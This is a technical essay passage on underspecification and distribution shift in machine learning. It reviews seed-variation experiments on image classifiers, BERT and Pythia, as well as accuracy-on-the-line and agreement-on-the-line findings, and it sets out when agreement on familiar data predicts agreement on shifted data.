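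Suppose every pedestrian in the Californian photographs has both a human outline and a sharp shadow. A road model can then find pedestrians equally well by either cue. In the flat light of a Norwegian winter, the shadows disappear. A model that relies on outlines still finds pedestrians, but one that relies on shadows misses them all.

In a structural failure, every model with the best possible score relies on a feature that fails under shift. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink could carry information from the doctor's examination that was missing from the rest of the image, so any model with the best possible score had to use it. Every well-trained model would therefore make the same mistake on unmarked skin. In an underspecified problem, a sound model is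 among the best scorers, but training may produce a different one.

Developers can look for underspecification by retraining a model with new random seeds. If the runs fail in different ways under shift, the training data did not determine how the model behaves there. If all the runs fail alike, the failure may be structural, or the training procedure may have a bias that selects the same member of F* every time. Agreement between reruns therefore does not rule out underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between seeds as a conservative indicator of it.

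### An epidemic with three possible peaks

The clearest example in the paper is a standard model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are susceptible and I are infected, and the numbers change according to

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. A forecaster estimates β and D from counts of infected people. At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the forecaster can estimate only this difference from the early counts.

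Suppose the rate is 0.2 a day, which doubles infections about every three and a half days, and that ten people in a city of one million are infected at first. Three pairs of values fit equally well:

| β (per day) | D (days) | R = βD | Infected on day 20 | Share of the city infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | about 536 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | about 545 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | about 546 | 48% |

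A gap of ten cases on day 20 is far smaller than the error in real case counts, yet the predicted peaks range from about 15,000 to 478,000 people.

The last column follows from the two equations. R is the number of people whom each early case infects on average. Infections peak when new infections balance recoveries, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/R. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating shows that the quantity I/N + S/N − (1/R) ln(S/N) stays constant throughout the epidemic. It is about 1 at the start, so substituting S/N = 1/R gives

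peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so the forecaster's equations were correct and only the parameters were unknown. They fitted β and D by gradient descent, which improves a first guess step by step. The initial guess for D determined which pair they got, and the range of guesses affected how widely the forecasts varied. If every forecaster in the city had started from the same guess, they would have agreed closely about the peak because of that shared guess, not because of anything about the epidemic.

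The example also shows that models can share concepts and still make different predictions. All three models have the same ontology and the same latent variables, a transmission rate β and an infectious period D. They differ only in the values they give these variables, yet their predictions differ by a factor of more than thirty. More early counts would barely help resolve the ambiguity, so epidemiologists use other kinds of evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, which constrain D, and surveys of social contact, which constrain β.

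### Retraining image classifiers

Large neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to write down F*, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned (trained further) 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, all starting from the same weights pretrained on 300 million images.

The shifted test was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions. Because ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, the fair baseline is the part of ImageNet that contains those classes. Pairs of models gave different answers at these rates:

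| Models | ImageNet | ImageNet, shared classes only | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Two ResNet-50 models trained by the same procedure disagreed on half of the ObjectNet photographs. Much of the increase over ImageNet accompanied a drop in accuracy. The models were right on 76% of ImageNet and only 26% of ObjectNet, and on both sets their disagreement rate was about two thirds of their error rate. The table alone therefore does not show that the models follow different rules. The models also shared many wrong answers. An average pair agreed on 49% of ObjectNet while each model was right on 26%, so the two gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the photographs.

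Differences in accuracy between runs are better evidence of different rules. On ImageNet, the accuracies of the ResNet-50 models had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, where accuracy averaged about 20%, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's ImageNet accuracy barely predicted its accuracy on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, but this was still more than D'Amour and colleagues would expect if errors had fallen at random among the models (p = 0.002). The variation on ImageNet was compatible with chance.

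Underspecification also occurs in linear models. In a study of genetic prediction, the team built 1,000 linear models of pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives from groups of genetic variants that people tend to inherit together. The models performed similarly on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, so choosing the model that scored best on the British group would have been a poor way to find one that did well on the other.

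### A hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment on language, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy began with the same pretrained weights, and only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples varied between runs.

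The copies performed similarly on familiar test sentences. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. It fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, although guessing would score 50%. The worst copy answered "yes" to every pair and the best answered "no" to two thirds, so the two disagreed on two thirds of the pairs.

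All the copies also shared some failures on the same test set. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but no copy scored above 4% on pairs like this. A developer who retrained the model and compared the copies for disagreement would have noticed the problem with swapped subjects and objects, but not the one with passive sentences.

All the copies shared one pretrained model, so McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of a larger BERT from different seeds and fine-tuned each of them 20 times. Among other things, they measured how strongly each model's judgements of sentence similarity correlated with the actual shares of women in various professions. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, while their scores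 on the similarity task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained copy resembled one another more than runs from different copies did, so the pretraining seed also had an effect.

These models are very small by current standards, and their specific mistakes matter less today than the pattern. Later researchers used McCoy's public copies to find out what distinguished the ones that had learned about word order.

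### Separate solutions inside the network

Training moves a network's weights towards values with a low loss, the average penalty on the training examples. To find out whether two trained networks θ_A and θ_B are variants of one solution, researchers can mix their weights,

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

and measure the loss as α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

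Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this with McCoy's models, using only familiar sentences to measure the loss. Models that did well on the word-order test connected to one another without a large barrier, as did models that did badly, but the loss rose between the two groups. When the researchers clustered the models by barrier height, the clusters matched different strategies. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

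Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging grammaticality. In the paraphrase task, longer training on the same data did not bring the clusters together. Some models near the boundary moved into the larger cluster, but those well inside the smaller one became more firmly settled there. The seed had sent these runs towards a different solution early in training.

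Familiar data can therefore contain evidence of a difference that doesn't show up in accuracy. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference in the network's late layers. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-order test and joined the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another. When the join was in the last quarter of the network, mixing a good copy with a bad one lowered accuracy on familiar sentences considerably, while mixing two copies from the same group barely lowered it. CKA, the global measure of representational similarity, separated the groups in the same late layers.

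This gives the internal half of premise 1 some practical value, because comparing activations on familiar inputs can reveal a divergence that comparing scores misses. But Brown and colleagues knew the groups in advance and did not try to discover them with CKA, which would be harder. The two clusters that Juneja and colleagues found also differed somewhat in accuracy on familiar inputs. And among the robust image classifiers that Klabunde and colleagues examined, similar representations did not usefully predict similar answers.

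### How much of the variation is noise

Two networks can score differently on a test set without differing in quality, because every test set is finite. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. With full-length training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage barely carried over.

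The explanation is that the runs made almost independent errors. Whether a network misclassified one picture revealed next to nothing about whether it would misclassify another. To estimate real differences in quality, Jordan subtracts from the observed variance the amount that independent errors would produce:

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ Var(errorᵢ)]

where n is the number of test pictures and errorᵢ is 1 if a run gets picture i wrong and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and independent errors accounted for 0.145. Because variances subtract and standard deviations do not, the remainder is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points. On familiar data the runs were practically equal in quality.

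They were not identical, however. In a related experiment, two runs gave different answers on about 5% of the test pictures, and the rate was almost the same when the runs differed only by a 0.1% change in one starting weight. Small differences grow during training, so "the seed" is mostly a label for this sensitivity rather than a specific cause.

Real differences in accuracy also appeared under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and applied the same correction on several test sets. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own test images and 0.071 on a newer set meant to follow the same distribution. It rose to 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on a collection of artistic and other unusual renditions, and 0.257 on sketches. These results support D'Amour and colleagues, but the differences are small. Two typical runs would differ by a fraction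 of a point on sketches, compared with tens of points on McCoy's swapped sentences.

Runs that did well on one shifted set also did not reliably do well on another. Accuracy on sketches explained about 14% of the variation in accuracy on the artistic renditions, many of which look like sketches, and almost none of the variation on ObjectNet. So a developer could not have identified a generally robust seed by testing on a single shifted set.

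A stronger challenge comes from ten benchmark datasets built around shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from new cameras. In eight of them, the standard deviation between repeated runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data, only slightly more than the 2.0 on familiar data. It rose more in the other two, but their shifted scores came from small subgroups and were bound to be noisier. The models still performed much worse under shift. In the hospital dataset, average accuracy dropped from 93% to 70%, while the standard deviation rose only from 5.2 to 6.4 points.

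The design of these datasets is a likely reason. Most include training data from several sources, such as many cameras, and the researchers chose their training settings using a shifted validation set. Both steps add information that can rule out members of F*. If the Californian photographs had included overcast days, a model that relied on shadows would have scored badly before anyone used it in Norway. D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, chose tests to probe properties that the training data left open. Underspecification therefore depends on both the training procedure and the particular shift, so a procedure can be well specified for a new hospital but badly specified for a new kind of scanner.

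The benchmark result also means less than it may seem to, because models can have stable accuracy and still disagree about individual inputs, as Jordan's runs on CIFAR-10 showed. If all models lose 23 points together, their similar accuracy isn't reassuring either, since they share the failure.

### Language models trained from several seeds

All the text experiments above used classifiers. Two studies from 2025 examined language models that generate text, using repeated pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of open models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks varied little across seeds, as did the linguistic information that simple classifiers could extract from the models' activations. The only two outliers were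 runs at the largest size that had sudden jumps in training loss.

The answers themselves were less stable. On two sets of science questions, the models' choices agreed with a kappa of about 0.5, which corresponds to agreement on about 62% of questions if the models pick each of four options equally often. Kappa had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, and fell as the models became more accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak was an artefact, because all the models at first preferred the same wrong answers.

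Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked the same effect in detail. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. For two models p and q that have read the same text c, the researchers measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ_w p(w | c) log [ p(w | c) / q(w | c) ]

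where the sum runs over all candidates w. They averaged this over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 positions in held-out text from the training collection.

The models went through four phases. For about the first 16 training steps, they all gave every word roughly the same probability. From then until step 256, they became much more alike because each was learning how often each word occurs, regardless of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context. After that, they slowly became more similar again. The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models came closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from one another.

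In the last phase, larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had begun. Models came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words they ended training further apart than at the start, and agreement on nouns, verbs and adjectives lagged behind agreement on function words. All this text came from the training distribution, so these results do not test agreement under shift. But rare words are the least familiar part of that data, and a single average over all words would have hidden the disagreement on them.

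Most models in use are trained further after pretraining, which gives them another chance to diverge. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition system built on a two-billion-parameter language model, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings and six random seeds. Every run began from the same released weights, so the seed could affect only dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training) and the order of the data.

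The six systems' word error rates, roughly the percentage of words they got wrong, differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The system with the best score on audiobooks had the worst on Common Voice. Common Voice is harder, but that explains only a minor part of the wider spread. The standard deviation was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Switching dropout off left most of the variation in place, which suggests the order of the training data as a cause.

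This is McCoy's pattern in a modern system, and it also affected who received good service. Among Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six systems differed by 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval for a single system was 1.76 points wide, but it reflects only the limited number of test recordings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) makes the same distinction for a fine-tuned language model. Runs that differed only in seed varied about twice as much as the usual error bar implied, even on one fixed benchmark.

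### Whether scale removes the divergence or moves it

Even given the results above, agreement on familiar inputs could become a better guide to agreement on novel cases as models grow, if underspecification is a weakness of small models. Some of the evidence suggests that it is. BiT models disagreed much less than ResNet-50 models on every test, and larger language models reconverged where small ones did not. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment on a system with eight billion parameters, the range on Common Voice shrank from 8.57 to 2.66 points. They used only three seeds for the larger system, and fewer runs tend to span a smaller range, but after a rough correction for this, the variation still fell by about half.

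However, the improvement was smaller on unfamiliar inputs. Compared with ResNet-50, BiT removed 62% of the disagreement on the shared ImageNet classes but 50% on ObjectNet. On corrupted images, the results were mixed. With BiT, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points for pixelated images, rose from 0.8 to 1.9 for images with altered contrast, and hardly changed for motion blur, at 0.7 and 0.8. The increase for contrast should be partly discounted, because ResNet-50 was right on only about 9% of those images, which left its accuracy little room to vary, while BiT was right on about 46%. A more capable model can classify some inputs that a weaker one could not, and its behaviour on them may then depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that, as models grow, underspecification could account for a larger share of the remaining room for improvement under shift.

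Larger models can also be less stable to train. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After the correction for test-set noise, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Other researchers have traced much of this instability to training settings that developers can change.

The effect of more data depends on what the data contain. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, variation in their main measure of fairness between speaker groups rose by about a third. Three passes through the 460 hours instead of one did not reduce it either. The variation fell when they extended the set to 960 hours with more varied recordings, although their experiment could not cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. These results are consistent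 with the formal account, in which more examples of the same kind leave F* mostly unchanged, while examples on which its members disagree can shrink it.

The role of pretraining is similarly ambiguous. The 30 BiT models started from the same pretrained weights, so part of their agreement may come from those weights rather than from their size or the richness of their data. Models from different companies do not share pretrained weights. But sharing them does not guarantee agreement, since McCoy's copies also started from the same pretrained weights and still diverged.

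None of these experiments repeats the pretraining of a model near the size of today's leading systems. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. The largest comparable set they mention has ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, and the intermediate checkpoints are not public. No one in this literature has measured whether two frontier models that differed only in seed would disagree on unusual inputs.

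## When agreement on familiar data forecasts agreement on shifted data

The retraining experiments compared models that performed almost equally well on familiar data. Comparisons among models of very different quality give premise 2 more support. Under many distribution shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar inputs predicts its accuracy on shifted inputs almost exactly. For pairs of neural networks, agreement on familiar inputs predicts agreement on shifted inputs by nearly the same rule.

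### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models that differed in architecture, random seed, amount of training data and length of training. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on held-out familiar data. For many shifts the points lay close to a single line, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line.

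The line is straightest after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so differences between good models look small on an ordinary axis, although a rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, stretches the two ends. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. On this scale, the pattern is

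Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

where the slope a and intercept b are the same for all the models but differ from one shift to another.

R² measures the fit as the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was above 0.99 on four image collections that use the same categories as CIFAR-10, 0.996 on ImageNetV2 (a repeat collection of ImageNet's test images), and 0.984 on satellite photographs taken years after the training images. On several shifts, old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

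Miller and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simplified world with two labels, +1 and −1. Inputs with label y are scattered around the point yμ in a space of d dimensions, with noise of size σ. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θ · x. If θ has length 1, its accuracy is Φ(θ · μ/σ). The shift multiplies the signal μ by α and the noise by γ, and moves the signal by β in a random direction Δ. Then

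Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ · Δ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ. The last term is therefore close to zero, which leaves a line with slope α/γ.

This explanation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the shift lies along a direction that only some classifiers rely on, θ · Δ is large for them and small for the others, and the points scatter. Fog that dims a whole road scene probably comes close to meeting this requirement, but flat winter light does not, because it removes the shadows that some road models use to find pedestrians.

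### Agreement on the line

*Rashomon Alignment* (2026) points out that output agreement, like representational similarity, depends on which inputs are chosen. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared how often neural networks agree on familiar inputs with how often they agree on shifted ones. Each point in their scatter plots is a pair of networks, with one agreement rate on each axis.

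On shifts where models' accuracy on shifted data was linearly related to their accuracy on familiar data, their agreement was too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement showed no such relationship on the other shifts. The pattern held for pairs of models with different architectures and for pairs of poor models. The table gives the fit for eight shifts and the agreement on shifted data that the published coefficients imply for a pair that agrees on 90% of familiar inputs.

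| Shifted data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Forecast from 90% familiar agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new images) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 80% |
| ImageNetV2 (new images) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 76% |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.998 | 0.995 | 86% |
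| Camera traps, new locations (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | none |
| Tissue slides, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | none |

For fog, the agreement line has slope 0.870 and intercept −0.239. These coefficients apply to probit values. Used on raw percentages, they would imply that two identical models, which agree on 100% of familiar inputs, agree on only 63% of foggy ones, which is impossible. The forecast for 90% agreement therefore takes three steps:

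Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.282

0.870 × 1.282 − 0.239 = 0.876

Φ(0.876) = 0.81

Because the two lines nearly coincide, developers can estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data, which may be expensive to obtain. Measuring agreement requires only the models' answers. A developer collects several models, measures each pair's agreement on familiar and shifted inputs, and fits a line to find a and b. Putting a model's familiar accuracy into the same equation then gives an estimate of its shifted accuracy. For a model with 90% familiar accuracy, the agreement line for fog gives 81%, and the line fitted to actual accuracies gives 80%.

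A refined version of this method had an average error of 1.45 percentage points on fog. Among the six well-fitted shifts in the table, its error was largest on CIFAR-10.2, at 3.9 points, and that was the only one where the two slopes differed significantly. On the tissue slides and the camera traps it was off by about 5 points, still better than most of the alternatives. The models can also be snapshots saved during a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

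This is the best evidence for premise 2, but it predicts less agreement on shifted data than on familiar data. In the fog example, disagreement nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. Agreement has to fall for the agreement line to match the accuracy line. If two models made exactly the same mistakes, they would still agree on every foggy image while their accuracy fell, and the agreement line would lie far above the accuracy line.

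The forecast also gives only the number of disagreements. Two road models that agree on 81% of foggy scenes might differ about distant trees or about pedestrians, and the forecast would be the same. Predicting which inputs the models will disagree on is a separate problem. For this, *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) trains a small network on ImageNet to predict how closely three vision models will agree about a given image. It then tests whether the network's predictions still match measured agreement on other datasets and on noisy images, without retraining.

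### How the lines fit with divergence between seeds

These regularities may seem to conflict with the finding that reruns of one training procedure can score equally on familiar data and behave differently elsewhere. Part of the answer lies in the definition of R²:

R² = 1 − (variance around the line) / (total variance)

Suppose that the shifted accuracies of several hundred assorted models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that individual models scatter around the line by 1 point. Familiar accuracy then predicts shifted accuracy very well across these models, with an R² of 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. But fifty reruns of one of the models would have almost identical familiar accuracies, so the line would give them all nearly the same forecast. Nearly all their variation under shift would be the 1-point scatter, so familiar accuracy would hardly predict the differences among them.

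The kind of shift also matters. Miller and colleagues reviewed D'Amour and colleagues' image results and found "no clear contradiction" with their own. They agree that models with similar accuracy on familiar images can vary widely in accuracy under some ImageNet corruptions, and they found the same on CIFAR-10. ObjectNet accuracy may vary more between reruns than ImageNet accuracy does, but ImageNet accuracy still predicts it across different models.

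D'Amour and colleagues accept the evidence of underspecification in one medical application, eye images, but find it less clear in the other, skin images. For the skin images, they ran four tests for excess variation, with p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower in about one of every nine sets of four tests.

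Tissue slides are the clearest case of divergence in Miller and colleagues' data. Models that were right on 95% of slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from a new one. The spread stayed wide after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Making stronger artificial changes to the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

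Even a perfect accuracy line would leave room for models to disagree about individual inputs, as the ResNet-50 reruns did on ObjectNet.

### A bound that loosens with distance

Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed an older theory that gives a guarantee instead of a forecast. Let H be a class of possible models, and let dis_P(h, h′) be the probability that models h and h′ give different answers to an input drawn from distribution P. The HΔH divergence between a familiar distribution P and a shifted one Q is twice the largest change in disagreement for any pair in the class:

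d(P, Q) = 2 · sup |dis_P(h, h′) − dis_Q(h, h′)|

Here "sup" is the largest value over all pairs h and h′ in H. For any particular pair, it follows that

|dis_P(h, h′) − dis_Q(h, h′)| ≤ ½ d(P, Q)

If half the divergence is 0.05, two models that agree on 90% of familiar inputs must agree on 85% to 95% of shifted ones. If half the divergence is 0.5, the range is 40% to 100%.

The bound is often uninformative for large neural networks. The class H contains every function the architecture can express, including functions that no ordinary training run would produce. If the networks are flexible enough to tell foggy images from clear ones, H will usually contain two models that agree on every clear image and disagree on every foggy one, like Goodman's green and grue rules. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound allows any level of agreement from 0% to 100%. This can happen even if fog barely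 affects the task, because the bound depends on whether a model could exploit the difference between the two distributions, not on whether trained models do.

Miller and colleagues point out that bounds of this type make shifted accuracy predictable only when they force it to be almost equal to familiar accuracy. In their experiments, shifted accuracy was often much lower than familiar accuracy but still predictable. However, the observed linear trends are not guaranteed to hold. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that the studies of agreement, including that of Baek and colleagues, do not establish conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

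### Foundation models

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained from scratch for one task. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and adapt it. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether the lines still match for these adapted models. In one experiment, they kept CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, unchanged and trained only a new final layer, or head. They produced each set of models by varying the head's starting weights, shuffling the order of the training data, or giving each run a different tenth of the data.

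Random starting weights, shuffled data and partial data all produced agreement that followed a line, but only random starting weights produced a line that matched the accuracy line. With shuffled or partial data, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal, which means the models agreed almost as often on shifted inputs as on familiar ones even though their accuracy had dropped. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy estimates based on these models were off by 37% and 36% of the true value on average, compared with 15% for heads with random starting weights. The pattern was similar when the researchers fine-tuned whole language models, but the differences were smaller.

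These models continued to agree because they shared nearly everything, including their mistakes. Stable agreement is therefore not necessarily a good sign for the argument about convergence.

Results were more encouraging for models with different origins. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven language models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested them on passages from other sources, such as newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. All the models fell on one line relating accuracy on Wikipedia to accuracy on the new passages, and the line for agreement between models closely matched it. Estimates of performance based on agreement were off by less than 5% on the Reddit and Amazon passages. Image models pretrained on different data, by contrast, can follow different lines. The researchers suspect that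 the language models' pretraining texts were more alike, so this pattern may depend as much on shared data as on the structure of language.

The language models had at most seven billion parameters, and most of the tasks had short answers that could be checked against a reference. The method also failed when the researchers compared pretrained models without fine-tuning. This is a serious gap, because people commonly prompt today's language models directly.

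### Curved and inverted trends

The regular lines come mostly from shifts that don't change how cues relate to labels. The trend can change when the training data contain a spurious correlation, meaning that a cue goes with the right answer there but not in general. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied datasets with such correlations, including one in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. They trained 500 models on each dataset. In the training data, 90% of the examples came from a majority group that fitted the pattern and 10% from a minority group that did not. The shifted test set contained both groups in equal numbers.

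The two accuracies are then different averages of the same two numbers:

familiar accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

shifted accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose model A is right on 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority, while model B, which relies more on the background, is right on 95% and 50%. Model B is more accurate on familiar data (90.5% against 87%) but less accurate on shifted data (72.5% against 75%). In the experiments, the relationship between majority and minority accuracy was curved, even on the probit scale. Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. On datasets with a rare group but no spurious correlation, the relationship was straight on the probit scale.

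The agreement and accuracy curves nearly coincided when there was no spurious correlation, but the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve when there was one, so an accuracy estimate based on agreement would be too high. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models made the same errors because they relied on the same misleading cue. The overestimate grows as the models rely more on a shared false rule.

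Faulty labels can reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained models to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They corrupted some of the training labels at random and added a spurious cue that was weaker in the shifted data. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, but when many were wrong, those models did worse on shifted data. On a dataset of satellite images, the positive trend returned when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorised the noisy labels.

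A positive trend across a whole dataset can also hide negative trends within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between several hundred and 4,200 models per dataset. They searched the shifted data for subsets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to do worse. In one case, models trained to detect whether anything was wrong in chest X-rays from four collections were tested on X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 shifted X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

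Anyone who searches thousands of images for a negative correlation might find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal persisted when the two groups had different architectures, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The reversed subset made up about half of a collection of online comments but only 6% of a set of sketches. Selecting the images least similar to the training data did not find these subsets.

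These results concern accuracy, not agreement, but they weaken the case for treating a regular line as evidence of shared, reliable concepts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious cues, and show that accuracy-on-the-line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined show the line, which suggests that those benchmarks do not change the spurious cues. They recommend datasets built around real disruptions, such as a pandemic. If they are right, the many good fits partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to study.

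New categories are a further exception. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10 to between 88% and 95% test accuracy. It tested how well a simple classifier could use their representations to sort images into classes absent from training. Accuracy on familiar data predicted this only weakly. Some measures of how familiar images were arranged in the networks' representations predicted failures much better.

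### What a user can check without labels

Once shifted inputs are available, a user can measure how often several models agree on them, see which inputs they disagree on, and test whether the pairs fall on a line. Baek and colleagues regard this test as the main advantage of their method, because a poor fit is a warning that the estimate may be wrong. The test would have given this warning for the tissue slides and the camera traps.

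A good fit is weaker evidence because a clear agreement line can have the wrong slope, as it did for the CLIP models trained on shuffled data. Models that share a spurious cue can also agree too often without any visible irregularity. A user can compare sets of models that differ in more ways, such as their starting weights or pretraining data, but models from every source may have learned the same false rule. Detecting that requires some labelled examples. Even 100 chosen at random would help, since they measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

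Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting performance under shift, including one that uses the rate of agreement directly. In theory, this method requires the models to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The models were badly calibrated on microscope images of cells, but the method's predictions still had a rank correlation of 0.979 with actual performance. On artistic and other unusual renditions of ImageNet objects, the correlation was 0.926.

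Users can't run any of these checks until the shifted inputs arrive. The slope and intercept vary between shifts, so 90% agreement on familiar data gave forecasts from 76% to 86% across the six well-fitted shifts in the table. Miller and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a line for a shift that resembles others with lines, but the user has to judge the resemblance. *STAMP* (2026) aims to predict generalisation without any data from the target distribution. Such a method has to rely on assumptions about the coming shift, and Baek and colleagues observe that no method can work for every shift without them.

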